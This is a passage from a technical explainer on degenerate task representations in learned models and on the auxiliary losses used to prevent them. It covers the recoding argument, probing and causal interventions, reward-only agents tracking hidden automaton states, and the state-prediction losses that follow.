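# Degenerate task representations in learned models, and the auxiliary losses used to prevent them

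## Why a good score does not settle what a model represents

A machine-learning model usually turns its input into its output in two stages. An encoder converts an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the representation, or latent state. An output head then computes an action, a label or a forecast from that list. Engineers mostly use end-to-end training, which adjusts the weights of both stages together to improve a score that depends only on the final output. The representation can therefore end up in a form that the designers did not plan and cannot read.

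Designers often want a model's internal representation to have a particular structure. A robot's representation should encode the positions of the objects on the table, and a chess program's should encode the state of the board. A degenerate representation satisfies the training objective but lacks this structure. Designers usually try to prevent this by adding an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that acts on the representation itself. The problem occurs in game-playing agents, robots that plan with a learned simulator, image classifiers built around named concepts, and language models that reason in text.

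### The parts of a model, on a row of five cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left, with a wall at each end. At each step it receives a picture of the row, then moves left, moves right or stays. It earns a reward of 1 only for steps that it begins in cell 4. The best behaviour is to go right from cells 1, 2 and 3, stay in cell 4, and go left from cell 5.

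This is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines it as a set of states (here, the cells), a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The agent receives a picture instead of a cell number, so it needs an encoder.

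A loss is a number that training pushes down. The task loss scores only the output, here the reward that the agent's actions bring in. With an auxiliary loss the objective becomes

total loss = task loss + λ × auxiliary loss,

where the weight λ sets how much the second term counts. On the row of cells, an engineer might attach a small extra network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. Its errors flow back into the encoder during training, and afterwards the engineer usually throws the extra network away. Echchahed and Castro point out that no theory guarantees that such additions help the main task, and that λ needs tuning. Some auxiliary losses even have a trivial solution, collapse, in which the encoder gives every picture the same numbers.

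Training data rarely single out one solution. A straight line passes through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), but so do infinitely many more complicated curves. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on the line. A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train afterwards to read a known quantity out of a frozen representation. In the row of cells, a probe would be trained to predict the cell number from the agent's latent state.

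Probes matter because behaviour alone is weak evidence of what a model represents. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, note that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, but few people would say it contains a model of the game. They define a representation as containing a model of the world's state only if a simple function, such as a linear one, can read that state out of it. They add that if an equally simple function can read the same quantity from the raw input, a successful probe is not evidence of what the network learned.

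### The recoding argument

Let E be the encoder and P the output head, so that the model computes P∘E, meaning first E and then P. Take any invertible map g on representations, that is, any relabelling that someone could undo. Replace the encoder with g∘E and the head with P∘g⁻¹. Then

(P∘g⁻¹)∘(g∘E) = P∘(g⁻¹∘g)∘E = P∘E.

The two models give the same output for every possible input. The task loss depends only on outputs, so it is the same for both models no matter how much data is added.

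Suppose the designer hopes the model will represent each cell in the row by just its number. The table compares this representation with a scrambled code and a coarser code that has only three values.

| Cell | Intended code | Scrambled code | Three-value code | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | right |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | right |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | stay |
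| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | left |

With the intended code, the head can compare the code with 4: below 4 means right, 4 means stay, and above 4 means left. With the scrambled code, it has to look up each code separately: 1, 3 and 5 mean right, 2 means stay, and 4 means left. Both agents take the same steps and collect the same reward. But from left to right, the cells have the scrambled codes 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, which don't follow the order of the cells. A linear probe for the cell number would explain all of the variance with the intended code and 1% with the scrambled one. A probe that could learn a five-entry lookup table would recover the cell number from both.

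Adding a next-state predictor does not by itself single out one labelling, because a flexible predictor can also learn the sequence 3, 5, 1, 2, 4. Fixing the law of motion in advance narrows the choice much more. *Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) studies models that encode an observation and then decode it again. It shows that if the model only has to reproduce its input, the encoder is "essentially unconstrained", by the same algebra as above. If the designer builds in the true rule of change m, the only relabellings a that remain possible are those that commute with it, a∘m = m∘a. For Newtonian motion, this still leaves open choices such as metres or inches. On the row of cells, the built-in rule "moving right adds 1, up to a maximum of 5" excludes every relabelling of the five codes except the one that changes nothing.

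The recoding argument is about what the loss can distinguish, and it assumes that the network can express both g∘E and P∘g⁻¹, which real networks often cannot. A head that can only draw one or two thresholds cannot undo the scramble in the table, so training would never settle there. It therefore helps to grade recodings by severity, as *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) does. The mildest grade only reorders and rescales the true factors, so Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ might become 2Z₃, −Z₁ and 0.5Z₂. A harsher grade also applies a separate invertible nonlinear function to each factor, which can make a linear probe fail even though no information is lost.

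Some theory suggests that ordinary training stays near the mild end. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) that a classifier with a linear head recovers the true factors behind its data up to a linear transformation. The proof assumes that the examples of each class cluster around a class centre in a particular way and that training reaches the global optimum. Their tests on simulated data, a standard benchmark for separating factors and ImageNet photographs broadly agree with the result. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends a related result to the inner layers of classifiers, GPT-style transformers and encoder-decoder models, which are nearly fixed up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation.

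That narrows the recoding problem a good deal, though a rotation is enough to make single coordinates unreadable. The result on inner layers also concerns agreement between optimal models, but two training runs can agree closely and both lack the variable the designer wanted.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A recoded representation, like the scrambled row, holds all the information, but in a form nobody chose. Someone who finds the map g can repair it without retraining the encoder.

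An incomplete representation lacks a variable. The three-value code in the table is incomplete because it merges cells 1, 2 and 3, but it still supports perfect play. What the encoder drops depends on what the head has to compute. If the head had to output each cell's value, meaning the return the agent can expect from there, the encoder could merge cells 3 and 5, since both are one step from the goal and have equal value. It would have to keep cells 1 and 2 apart. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the general point for world models, which are learned models that predict how actions change a situation. A latent state can suffice for forecasting observations and still drop distinctions that affect reward, and a compact state that suffices for control can drop most of the visible scene.

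Models are sometimes meant to leave things out. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats two models of an environment as equivalent if they produce the same updates to an agent's value estimates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A model can then omit large parts of the environment without making planning worse. As the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models are equivalent, until only the exact model of the environment remains. Whether a representation is incomplete therefore depends on what it will later be used for.

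The other two kinds arise only where a designer has named parts of the representation. A mislabelled variable holds something other than the quantity it is named for. If training left the distance to the goal in the agent's "position" slot, the agent could still do well on many layouts. Networks with built-in logical rules are prone to such errors, known as reasoning shortcuts. An overloaded variable holds the quantity it is named for and something else as well. In cell 3, the position slot might hold 3.0 when the battery is full and 3.1 when it is flat. Rounding the number gives the correct position, and a probe for position passes, but the head still uses the decimal part.

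The kinds overlap. If two named slots trade contents, the representation as a whole is only recoded, and both names are wrong.

### Naming a part does not give it a meaning

In his post *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, Thomas Kehrenberg argues that we should expect mislabelled variables by default. He wants world models that people can read, so that a programmer could point to the part that encodes diamonds and write a goal in terms of it. He starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised, uncomputable prediction method that considers every possible program and keeps those that reproduce the observations so far. These programs predict well, but a person would have great trouble finding the part that encodes diamonds in them.

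One apparent fix is to supply the physics. Programmers write a quantum-chemistry simulator whose states they know how to interpret, then keep it fixed. The search may vary only the simulator's initial state and a set of "bridging laws" that translate each simulated state into a predicted observation. No observations enter while the simulation runs, so the initial state must contain everything the predictions need. If the predictions are right, one would hope to find the real world's atoms in the simulated state, including those that make up diamonds.

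Kehrenberg argues that the search would instead find an initial state in which the simulated atoms form a computer, since a quantum-chemistry simulator is rich enough to simulate one. The simulator would run this computer, and the bridging laws would read predictions off its output. The computer can run a better approximation of physics than the simulator does, with detail only where it matters, whereas the intended solution has to track every particle on the planet at the same resolution. The simulated atoms would then not represent real atoms. In terms of the recoding argument, the bridging laws are an output head flexible enough to produce the right answer from almost any content of the state.

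This is a thought experiment. In support of the general point, Kehrenberg judges that far fewer combinations of initial state and bridging laws use the simulator as intended than use it in some other way. He does not prove this, and a search with a suitable inductive bias could still favour the rare intended solutions. He expects that banning embedded computers would only lead the search to some other unintended solution.

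His follow-up, *An introduction to modular induction and some attempts to solve it* (2025), contains a case where the failure follows from a formula. The aim there is to sort the contents of a world into categories such as "oak tree". Each category has a prototype P, and each instance Iᵢ costs as much storage as it takes to derive it from the prototype. With K for the length of the shortest program that produces something, and cᵢ for bookkeeping such as coordinates, a category costs

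K(P) + Σᵢ [K(Iᵢ | P) + cᵢ].

The search minimises the total length over all categories. The shortest solution has one prototype and one instance, each of which is the entire world, because one large program can share code among all its parts and splitting it can only add length. Calling something a "prototype" did not constrain the search. Kehrenberg tried several fixes, but none worked. He is more hopeful about a cruder scheme that can store only exactly repeating patterns, which fits his view that structures can be misused above some threshold of expressive power.

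Practitioners have run into the same problem. In a passage Kehrenberg quotes, the 1997 paper that introduced the LSTM, a network with dedicated memory cells, warned that early in training the network would "abuse" those cells, for example as constant offsets that store nothing over time. *Dreams of AI alignment*, a post on suggestive names, quotes a complaint that writing GOAL in a program gives programmers a feeling of enormous power, and that the feeling is an illusion.

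A convolutional network, an image model that slides the same small filter over every part of a picture, can learn to use an object's position. Kehrenberg gives it as an example of a structure that does hold, on the grounds that it can only express solutions that ignore position, so training has nothing to misuse. But Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) had already shown otherwise in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. They placed an identical patch in the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image and tested whether a network with one convolutional layer, one 5×5 filter and a final maximum over all positions could tell the two cases apart. A network that ignored position could only guess, but this one classified perfectly, because near the border part of the filter's response falls outside the image, and this effect depends on location. Deeper networks can use the cue far from the border. A standard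 18-layer model could still locate a patch 128 pixels from the edge, which is further than any pixel in an ordinary 224×224 input. Processing the borders so that every filter value is applied to every pixel removes the cue.

The correction undermines Kehrenberg's example but supports his larger point. The architecture failed to rule out one thing it was supposed to, and the model learned to use it when trained on a task that rewarded position.

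A commenter on the post agreed with the diagnosis but disputed the remedy. Designers can make a model readable by limiting what it can express, they said, but can also leave it unrestricted and think harder about which of its components could match human concepts. The concept of a strawberry has to survive when the learner moves to a new theory of physics, so one can look for it in the information that many different successful hypotheses should share. In related work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries to locate a concept by searching for the reason behind correlations in a model's output. Its test case is the glider, a small moving pattern in a simple grid world, and ARC expects the same approach to apply to a strawberry inside a model of quantum field theory.

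The commenter concedes that this "doesn't get us all the way there", but it does change which mismatches are serious. Finding the concept after training is a real alternative to forcing it into a named slot beforehand, as long as the encoder has scrambled the concept rather than discarded it.

### What a mismatch costs when the score is good

Suppose all three agents have perfect scores with the reward at cell 4 of the row, and the reward then moves to cell 2. The agent with the intended code needs to change only one number in its head, the threshold, from 4 to 2. The agent with the scrambled code needs a new list of actions, which it can learn only by visiting the cells one at a time, because its codes don't show that cells 3, 4 and 5 lie on the same side of the goal. The agent with the three-value code has the same code for cells 1, 2 and 3, which now require three different actions, so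 no head can succeed until someone retrains the encoder.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a comparable difference between two networks that draw visually identical pictures of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked, without a target image. The researchers then reset the weights of the same architecture and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and separate neurons control features such as the mouth and the eyes, whereas in the copy, symmetry appears only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close one eye, but in the copy it smears the picture.

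Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy is merely recoded, in which case its features would look orderly after a rotation. The disorder remained when they re-plotted the neurons along their main directions of variation and when they changed the weights in random directions. So the difference seems to lie in how the network computes the picture, and not only in the choice of coordinates. It is less clear how far this applies to large models, because the evidence is a handful of small images and human taste guided the bred networks. Their example from language is GPT-3, a model from 2020, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials out of three but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors fade in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder could persist even when the errors are gone.

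The remaining problem is for people who want to inspect or correct a model. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states that two representations can agree on everything anyone observes and still differ under intervention. For example, an operator who believes that the agent on the row stores its cell number might overwrite the latent state with a 2 to indicate that the agent is in cell 2. With the original reward in cell 4, an agent with the intended code goes right, toward the reward, but an agent with the scrambled code stays where it is because 2 stands for cell 4 in that code.

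## Agents trained on reward alone: when they learn the task's hidden state

The agent on the row of cells can see where it is at every step. In many tasks no single observation shows the state, so the agent has to infer it from everything it has seen and remember it. A customer-support agent, for example, may need to remember whether the user has already logged in. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether agents trained only on reward come to represent such a hidden state. The tasks are small enough that Allchin knew the true state at every step and could calculate the best possible score.

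### A task with a known hidden state

Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it reads symbols. One of the simplest is parity, in which the machine reads 0s and 1s and its state is "even" or "odd" depending on how many 1s it has read. A 1 therefore switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

At each step there is a 50% chance that the agent chooses the next symbol. Otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it chooses at the current step, and how many steps remain, but never the state. Its only reward comes at the end and is 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state, which for parity is "even", and 0 otherwise. The symbols determine the state completely, so the agent can work it out by keeping track of them.

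Backward induction, which means working back from the last step, gives the best achievable success rate. Let V(q, r) be the probability of success from state q with r steps left, if the agent plays as well as possible. With no steps left, V is 1 in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. For earlier steps,

V(q, r) = c × maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) × meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1),

where δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a, and c is the probability that the agent controls a step. On parity with one step left, an agent in control can always finish on "even", while a random symbol does so half the time. So V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from either state. Because both states have the same value at that point, the value is 0.75 at every earlier point too. Random play succeeds half the time, or 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin gives all rewards as fractions of the optimum,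 so an agent that scores 0.67 on parity is no better than chance.

The calculation also shows why parity is hard to learn. Only the last symbol matters, and only when the agent controls it, but the agent must count every earlier symbol to choose it correctly.

Allchin trained a linear probe to read the true state from the agent's internal features while the agent played. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. A low gap could mean that the network is unable to represent the state, so Allchin also trained the same architecture directly on the correct states. The main architecture, a GRU (a recurrent network that updates a memory vector at each step), then predicted the state with 100% accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So when a reward-trained GRU lacks the state, it has failed to learn a representation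 that its architecture can support.

### How much depends on the training method

Allchin compared two common training algorithms, A2C and PPO. Both train a policy (the actor) together with a network that estimates expected return (the critic). PPO, the stronger of the two, reuses each batch of experience for several updates and limits how far each update can move the policy. Allchin ran each algorithm in two versions, one that credited earlier actions with the full final reward and one that credited them with a discounted share of it. In the second task in the table, the symbols form a binary number, and the agent receives a reward if that number is divisible by 3.

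| Training | Credit to earlier steps | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | full | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C | discounted | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO | full | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO | discounted | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |
| Random play | – | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |

On parity, A2C never beat random play, and its features contained almost no trace of the state. PPO raised both the reward and the probe gap, but results varied a lot between the five runs, and the gap stayed well below those reached by direct training (about +0.46 and +0.60). Before running PPO, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations for A2C's failure, a weak optimiser or a reward too sparse to teach the state, and a rule for deciding between them. The results favoured the weak optimiser, and Allchin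 dropped an earlier conclusion that sparse reward cannot teach a hidden state.

With five times the training budget, A2C improved on divisibility by 3, reaching a reward of 0.95 and a probe gap of +0.34, but it remained at the level of random play on parity.

Larger counters are harder for PPO as well. Allchin raised the divisor k, which is also the machine's number of states, from 2 to 11, and compared each agent trained on reward alone with one also trained to predict the true state. The reward-only agent's probe gap was 99% of the other agent's at k = 3, between 52% and 61% at k = 5, 7 and 9, and 31% at k = 11, where the reward was only 0.46 of the optimum.

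### Why reward says little about early choices

Suppose the agent chooses the third symbol in a parity episode, and the environment picks at least one later symbol at random. That random symbol makes "even" and "odd" equally likely, whatever the agent chose, unless the agent reacts to what it sees afterwards. The final reward then carries no information about the choice. The choice affects the outcome only when the agent controls all s remaining steps, which happens with probability cˢ. With c = 0.5 and ten steps to go, this probability is less than one in a thousand.

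For larger counters, a random symbol shrinks the differences between the states' prospects without wiping them out. If σ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks them, Allchin proves that the average learning signal for an early action is at most proportional to

(c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ.

For parity, σ is 0, which gives cˢ again. For divisibility by 5, σ is about 0.81, so the bound falls to roughly 37% of its starting value after ten steps. The proof assumes that the agent's later choices don't depend on the symbols it sees, which is reasonable for an agent at the start of training but not for a competent one. The proof therefore identifies a bottleneck but does not show that learning must fail. Learning improved when Allchin added intermediate rewards based on V, which give credit at every step, and this is some evidence for the bottleneck. The probe gaps rose to +0.30 on parity and +0.35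 on divisibility by 3.

In the machines for parity and divisibility by an odd number, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Allchin calls such machines permutation automata, because each symbol only permutes the states. Their current state can depend on every earlier symbol, so an agent has to track the whole history. By contrast, in a two-state machine that records only whether the last symbol was a 0, each symbol sends both states to the same next state, so earlier symbols are irrelevant. Anyone with the transition table can check whether a machine is a permutation automaton before training starts.

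To test whether being a permutation automaton predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five GRU agents on each with PPO. An automaton counted as a failure if the probe achieved on average less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. The agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. A nonlinear probe confirmed 103 of these 106 failures. With the cut-off set anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, between 75% and 87% of the permutation automata counted as failures.

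Allchin tested whether the agents had dropped only distinctions they didn't need, as the three-value code does when it merges cells 1, 2 and 3. The test merged all states that have the same value and the same best actions at every remaining length, then scored the probes again. No automaton changed category, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, though the test could still count some distinctions that the best action at a given moment does not require.

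The failure rate doesn't measure how common the problem is in practice, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata. The ones predicted to be hardest make up about 1% of suitable random machines. Permutation automata do occur in practice. The checksum rule for EAN product barcodes gives one with 20 states, and the agent's probe gap on it was only +0.03. But Allchin also extracted automata from seven real process logs, including loan applications, hospital billing and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and the agents learned all of them.

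### High reward without the state was rare

In Allchin's experiments, agents rarely scored well without representing the state. Of the 106 automata on which the probe failed, agents reached at least 85% of the optimal reward on only two, and the median was 48%. An engineer looking only at the scores would have noticed a problem in nearly every case.

The engineer could not have diagnosed the problem from the score. On a task that requires the sequence to end in 1000, the agent earned 0.41 of the optimum although the probe gap was +0.62. On the barcode task, it earned 0.18 and its representation lacked the hidden state. Allchin calls the first a planning gap and the second a perception gap. Across nine tasks on which the agent fell at least 0.25 short of the optimum, probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. The distinction matters because a better representation may not help much if the agent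 already represents the state but acts badly on it.

A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5, a 2024 family of language models, also produced no case of high reward without the state. The model had to choose symbols without writing out any reasoning. Before any training on the task, a probe could already read the remainder after division by 7 with 87% accuracy over eight symbols, against 14% by chance. In several runs the reward rose close to the optimum and then collapsed below random play, while the state remained readable. This experiment differs from training a small network from scratch because the model already encoded much of the state.

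### Readable information may go unused

A planning gap raises the question of whether the agent uses the state that the probe finds, which probing alone can't settle. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes the usual response, causal probing, in which researchers remove or alter a network's representation of a property and measure how the output changes. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) adds that the task should be one the model can solve only by using that property. A model that solves such a task must use the property somewhere, so removing the right encoding should hurt its performance.

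Evidence from probes and evidence from interventions can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet replacing the same parts changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that an intervention should remove all of the target property and leave unrelated information alone. If an edit also damages other information, that damage could be what changes the behaviour.

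Allchin's intervention moves the agent's features along the direction that the probe associates with a different state. If the agent uses that direction, its preferred action should change to the one that suits the new state. The control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. On a task that requires the sequence to end in 101, where the agents have a planning gap, the edit produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, against 4% to 7% for the random edit. In two of the runs, the edit did no better than the control, so there is no evidence that those agents used the state along this direction, even though a probe could decode it.

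Allchin ran the same test on seven agents that had also been trained to predict the true state. The edit produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for the random edit. These agents' policies used the state information, though an auxiliary loss could in principle leave it in a part of the representation that the policy ignores.

### Predicting the state, or predicting what comes next

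An auxiliary loss for predicting the true state requires that state as a training label, so Allchin treats it as an upper bound rather than a practical method. Its effect on PPO depended on how well the agent did without it. At k = 2 and k = 3, where PPO alone already learned the state, the loss changed the reward by −0.01 and +0.03. It raised the reward by 0.26 at k = 5 and by 0.43 at k = 11.

A practical loss has to use something the agent observes. Allchin first had the agent predict the symbol of the current step. On parity and divisibility by 3, this did not help and sometimes lowered the reward. The environment draws its symbols at random regardless of the state, so predicting them does little to make the agent learn the state.

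Allchin then gave the agent an extra signal at each step. With probability β the signal identified the machine's new state, and otherwise it was noise. The auxiliary loss was the error in predicting this signal before it arrived. The table gives the results for divisibility by 5 and for a version of the task with an extra action that leaves the state unchanged.

| Condition (divisibility by 5) | Reward | Probe gap |
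|---|---|---|
| Original task, no auxiliary loss | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| Extra "hold" action, no auxiliary loss | 0.89 | +0.27 |
| Signal is pure noise (β = 0), with prediction loss | 0.50 | +0.14 |
| Signal informative 10% of the time, no prediction loss | 0.90 | +0.38 |
| Signal informative 10% of the time, with prediction loss | 0.93 | +0.47 |

Predicting noise didn't help. When the signal was informative a tenth of the time, the agent's probe gap matched that of an agent trained on the true state. Most of the improvement came from the better observations rather than the prediction loss, since the reward reached 0.90 without any auxiliary loss (fourth row). On sequences of 65 to 128 symbols, longer than any in training, the loss raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80, although the results varied considerably between runs.

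The true state may also be the wrong target. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) argues that to act well, an agent needs the value gradient rather than a full estimate of the state. The value gradient is how much the expected future cost would change if each state variable changed slightly. The paper's auxiliary loss trains the actor's memory so that a linear function can read this gradient from it. The target comes from the critic, which already estimates future returns, so the loss needs no hand-supplied labels.

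They tested the idea on a simulated oscillator that the agent has to bring to rest while seeing only part of its state. A linear function of the true state explains 87% of the variance in the optimal gradient, which gives a benchmark for an agent that tracks the state perfectly and does nothing more. Only one of six recurrent architectures clearly exceeded its benchmark after training on reward alone, but five did with the added loss. The loss also helped the memory track the state itself. For the LSTM, a linear probe explained 97% of the variance in the state, up from 81%. On two simulated humanoid robots, the loss raised the average return for all three architectures tested, though only slightly for the one that had done best without it.

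### Explanations worked better than reconstruction

If the useful targets are those that carry information about the task, a loss that trains the agent to encode more information in general may not help. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on an odd-one-out game. The agent is in a room with four objects and earns a reward for picking the one that is unique in some respect, such as its colour. The objects come in pairs in the other respects, so the agent has to compare all of them.

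During training, the environment produced short explanations. Some described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent, and others gave the reason a choice was right or wrong. An auxiliary loss trained the agent to predict this text from its memory, and the agent received no explanations during testing. In a two-dimensional version of the game, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91% of the time, and agents trained without them 62%. In a three-dimensional version, where guessing would give 25%, the figures were 93% and 30%.

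All the agents in the two-dimensional comparison also had a reconstruction loss, which trained them to reproduce their input image. This loss provides far more information per step than a sentence does, but it wasn't enough without explanations. Agents with explanations still did well when the researchers removed it. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come from merely predicting text. Supplying the explanations as input didn't help either, and it reduced the benefit of predicting them, presumably because the agents could copy them to the output.

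Another of their experiments sets up the case that was rare in Allchin's, where an agent earns high reward without the intended representation. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by looking at any one of these. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents trained without explanations chose the object with the unique colour 55% of the time, the one with the unique shape 24% and the one with the unique texture 15%. When the explanations in training mentioned only one feature, agents chose by that feature 88% of the time for shape, 86% for texture and 96% for colour. The rewards were identical in all these conditions, so the auxiliary loss alone determined which feature the agent relied on. The results also suggest that this case is rare only where the task offers no easy substitute for the intended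 representation.

The method requires somebody to know the right explanation. Here the environment generated the text automatically from the true properties of the objects. Agents without explanations learned just as fast as agents with them when only position and colour, the two easiest features to learn, were ever relevant.

### Which features carry over to a new goal

In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) instead compared auxiliary losses by whether the resulting representation helped an agent learn new tasks faster than one that started from scratch. They trained agents to reach one goal in a small maze, froze the encoder, and trained a new value network on top of it for each of 173 goal positions. This test is a larger version of moving the reward from cell 4 to cell 2.

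The comparison covered agents trained with eight auxiliary losses and agents trained with none. The losses' targets included the input image, the next latent state, the immediate reward, the agent's coordinates, and the values of extra goals that the agent was never sent to. Reconstructing the image and predicting the reward generally did not help. The ranking of the other losses depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies to its internal numbers. With the standard choice, ReLU, predicting the values of the extra goals helped most, and predicting long-run future features was among the worst options. With an alternative that spreads each number over 20 bins and activates only a few of them, predicting long-run future features was among the best options, and predicting the extra goals' values hurt transfer. Switching to this alternative improved transfer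 more than any auxiliary loss did, and the features learned with it transferred well even without an auxiliary loss.

Wang and colleagues also measured properties of the 150 representations. One of them, diversity, is high when states with similar values get different representations. An encoder that merged the equally valued cells 3 and 5 of the row would score low on it. With ReLU, representations with low diversity clearly transferred worse. But no property was best at its extreme, and the most successful representations had medium diversity. These are correlations, found mainly in one maze, but they suggest that a designer needs to consider the network when choosing an auxiliary loss.

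### Reward alone can teach an agent what to ignore

Some researchers doubt that agents need auxiliary losses for this at all. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, consider agents whose input is a list of variables, many of them irrelevant. They multiply each input xᵢ by a learned weight between 0 and 1,

x̃ᵢ = sigmoid(θᵢ) × xᵢ,

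and train the numbers θᵢ on the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective. The weights all start at 0.5 and don't depend on the current observation. The method adds no further loss.

They tested it on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and swimming, after adding 40 irrelevant variables to the input. Half of these were random noise and half were functions of the agent's own actions. Ordinary agents did much worse with the extra variables. Agents with the learned weights did almost as well as agents that saw only the relevant variables. The method also did better on average than a more elaborate one that learns models of the environment to decide what is relevant.

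A small regression problem shows part of the reason. Suppose the correct answer is Y = mX + c, and the model also receives an irrelevant number D, uniform between 0 and 1. Since D averages ½, a weight on D can supply part of the constant c. When D contributes too much, the error gradient typically lowers its input weight. The model eventually unlearns its use of D, but this unlearning slows training even with unlimited data.

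Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent agents on reward in mazes and a simulated mountain hike. They estimated how much information the agents' memory contained about the belief, meaning the probabilities of the possible states given everything seen so far. During training, this information increased for variables that matter to the task and decreased for irrelevant ones. Agents with more of the relevant information earned higher returns.

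These results are compatible with Allchin's because the tasks differ. Senapati and Hanna's input weights only have to select among variables already in the input, and the same variables are irrelevant at every step. In parity, no input contains the count, so the agent has to construct it, and the reward helps very little until it has done so. Lambrechts and colleagues' agents did have to build a belief from memory, which shows that reward can be enough for that too, at least in some environments.

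The learned weights have limits even for selection. They rarely reach exactly 0 or 1, and on a difficult swimming task they separated relevant from irrelevant variables only weakly, although the ranking was correct. Either the actor's loss or the critic's loss could train them, but when both losses trained a single shared set of weights, the weights became degenerate and the returns fell almost to zero.

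## How state-prediction losses work and how they collapse

Allchin's agents benefited from predicting a signal that carried information about the hidden state but not from predicting noise, so the effect of a prediction loss depends on its target. A state-prediction loss trains a model to predict what follows an action. Designers mostly choose among three targets: the next observation, the model's own encoding of that observation, and a quantity measured outside the model.

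### Three targets and what each one preserves

Let o be the current observation, a the action and o′ the next observation. The encoder E turns o into a code E(o), and a transition model T predicts the next code, T(E(o), a). A decoder D can produce an image from a code, and a small head H can predict a measured state s′ from a code. Each loss is an average over recorded steps.

| Target | Loss | What the code must keep | What the code may drop |
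|---|---|---|---|
| Next observation (reconstruction) | ‖D(T(E(o), a)) − o′‖² | Everything predictable in the picture | Unpredictable noise |
| Own encoding (latent prediction) | ‖T(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² | Nothing | Everything |
| Measured state | ‖H(T(E(o), a)) − s′‖² | Whatever helps to predict s′ | Everything else |

Suppose the pictures of the row of cells also show wallpaper, which changes between episodes, and a one-pixel light that comes on when the battery is low. A model trained on reconstruction has to store the wallpaper, because it fills most of the picture. If the code is small, the battery light may be lost, because getting one pixel wrong barely increases the loss. *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (François-Lavet and Precup, 2019) raises both problems. A reconstruction loss can preserve the colour of other cars, which a self-driving car doesn't need,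 and lose something crucial that takes up few pixels.

If the measured target is the cell number, the code can drop both the wallpaper and the light. This is a form of grounding, which means tying the representation to a quantity measured outside the model. It requires a sensor or simulator to supply that quantity. The code can still be scrambled if H is flexible enough to unscramble it. If H only copies the first coordinate of the predicted code, that coordinate has to match the measurement.

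Latent prediction needs neither a decoder nor a sensor. It is the basis of joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the code of one view of the world from the code of another. The planning agent TreeQN, covered in the next section, has a related loss.

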